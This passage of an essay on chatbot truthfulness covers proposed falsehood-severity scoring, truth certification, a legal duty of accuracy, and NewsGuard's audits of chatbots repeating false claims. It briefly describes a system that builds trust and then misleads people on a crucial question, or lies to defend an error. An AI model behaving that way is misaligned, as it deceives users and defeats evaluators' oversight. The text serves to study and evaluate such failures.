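A higher value of a makes outright falsehoods count for more relative to half-truths. With a = 1, ten half-truths that each score 0.5 have a total severity of 5, the same as five outright falsehoods. With a = 3, the ten half-truths total only 1.25.

They also warn that a system could build up a good record and then exploit it. Suppose it states ten claims, each with 90% confidence, and nine are obviously true but the tenth is false. Its confidence matches its success rate, yet it has misled people on the one question where they needed the truth. Evaluators should therefore search for the worst answers as well as measure average accuracy. One of their suggestions is to ask follow-up questions after an error and require that the system never lie to defend it.

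As with published training data, users can't easily confirm that the system they are using is the one that was certified. Occasional audits and the threat of losing the certificate could discourage cheating. A more serious danger is that a government or party could take control of the judges and use them for censorship. Evans and colleagues therefore want the rules to target egregious falsehoods, leave room for unconventional views and begin with experiments in narrow fields. The US order on "woke AI" illustrates the danger by combining a demand for truthfulness with the government's own view of which ideas are dogma.

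### A legal duty to tell the truth

The law could deter companies from releasing untruthful chatbots if the risk to their reputation does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for such a duty in European law and found only limited ones in particular sectors, such as science, education and archives. Libel law protects people's reputations, so it may not apply when a chatbot oversimplifies history. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but users can't tell from this whether its answers are true.

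Wachter and colleagues use the term "careless speech" for confident answers that contain subtle inaccuracies, missing context or bias. They consider it a greater risk than obvious hallucinations, because experts may believe it too and the harm builds up gradually. They propose that providers have a duty to reduce it by aligning models with the truth and drawing on a wide, representative range of sources. The most promising precedent they found is a German case in which the Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory suggestions generated by its autocomplete software.

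The duty would give providers a reason to care about accuracy whether or not they published their data. Wachter and colleagues do want one kind of openness, in which democratic processes guide how companies align models with the truth. That would let the public debate the choice of standards, which matters more for this purpose than releasing the weights.

Enforcement would be difficult. "Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" acknowledges that careless speech is hard to measure, and a court can't fine a company for a gradual loss of nuance unless someone can show that it happened. The standard proposed by Evans and colleagues is easier to apply because it concerns individual statements, but for the same reason it would miss answers in which every sentence is true but the overall picture is misleading.

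### NewsGuard's repeated audits

Audits can begin without a new law or the companies' permission. NewsGuard has regularly tested leading chatbots on false claims in the news, choosing new claims as they spread, which makes it harder for companies to prepare. For the first year it published only combined results, which could not affect any particular company's reputation. In September 2025 it published each chatbot's score by name (NewsGuard, 2025). The share of answers containing a false claim ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi (Desmarais, 2025).

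According to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), chatbots' average rate of false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. Over the same period, chatbots gained web search and stopped declining to answer. The table also includes results from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). An asterisk marks a figure calculated by subtracting the other two from 100%.

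| Month | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51%* |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65%* |

The headline is accurate but incomplete, because chatbots repeated almost twice as many falsehoods in August 2025 as a year earlier but also debunked more. Their "fail rate", which NewsGuard had defined in July as false claims plus non-responses, improved from 49% to 35%. The percentage of debunks minus the percentage of false claims barely changed, going from 33 points to 30. Whether the chatbots got better therefore depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer, and it is much worse for someone who wants to avoid propaganda.

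The fail rate also varies from month to month. It was 40% in June 2025, 25% in July and 35% in August. Recent rounds have used ten false claims, so if each counts equally, one claim that fools every chatbot adds ten points to the average fail rate. Individual chatbots are even harder to rank. With 30 questions, as in NPR's test, a chatbot that debunks 75% of stories has a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 points, even if the questions are independent. A reputation should rest on many rounds, because a single round may mostly reflect which stories were spreading that month.

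In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NPR's July result was similar, with about three-quarters of stories debunked, but the questions and chatbots differed. NewsGuard's latest audit examined sources instead of false claims. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The other answers that cited these sites left out something a voter would want to know, though the audit doesn't show that they were false.

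NewsGuard has a financial interest in the results, since it sells ratings of news sources and benefits if chatbots seem to need them. Companies also dispute such tests. Google told NPR that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context. These objections are reasons to have several auditors with different methods, and Full Fact's project adds another auditor. But they don't justify ignoring the results, which anyone with the questions and access to the chatbots could try to reproduce.

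Public corrections do not always reach chatbots' answers. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after its fact-checkers wrote about them. On Wikipedia, a volunteer could have corrected the article that day. For a chatbot's answer to change, its maker has to notice the correction and act on it, or the chatbot has to find the correction in a search and use it instead of the original falsehood.

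A bad audit result hurts a chatbot's maker only if customers, journalists or regulators see it and respond. NewsGuard tested the same 11 products again for its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), but the public page describes the test without giving the rate, and readers have to fill in a form to download the report. Few people choosing a chatbot will do that, so in this case the auditor could help the public more by being open than the chatbot's maker could.
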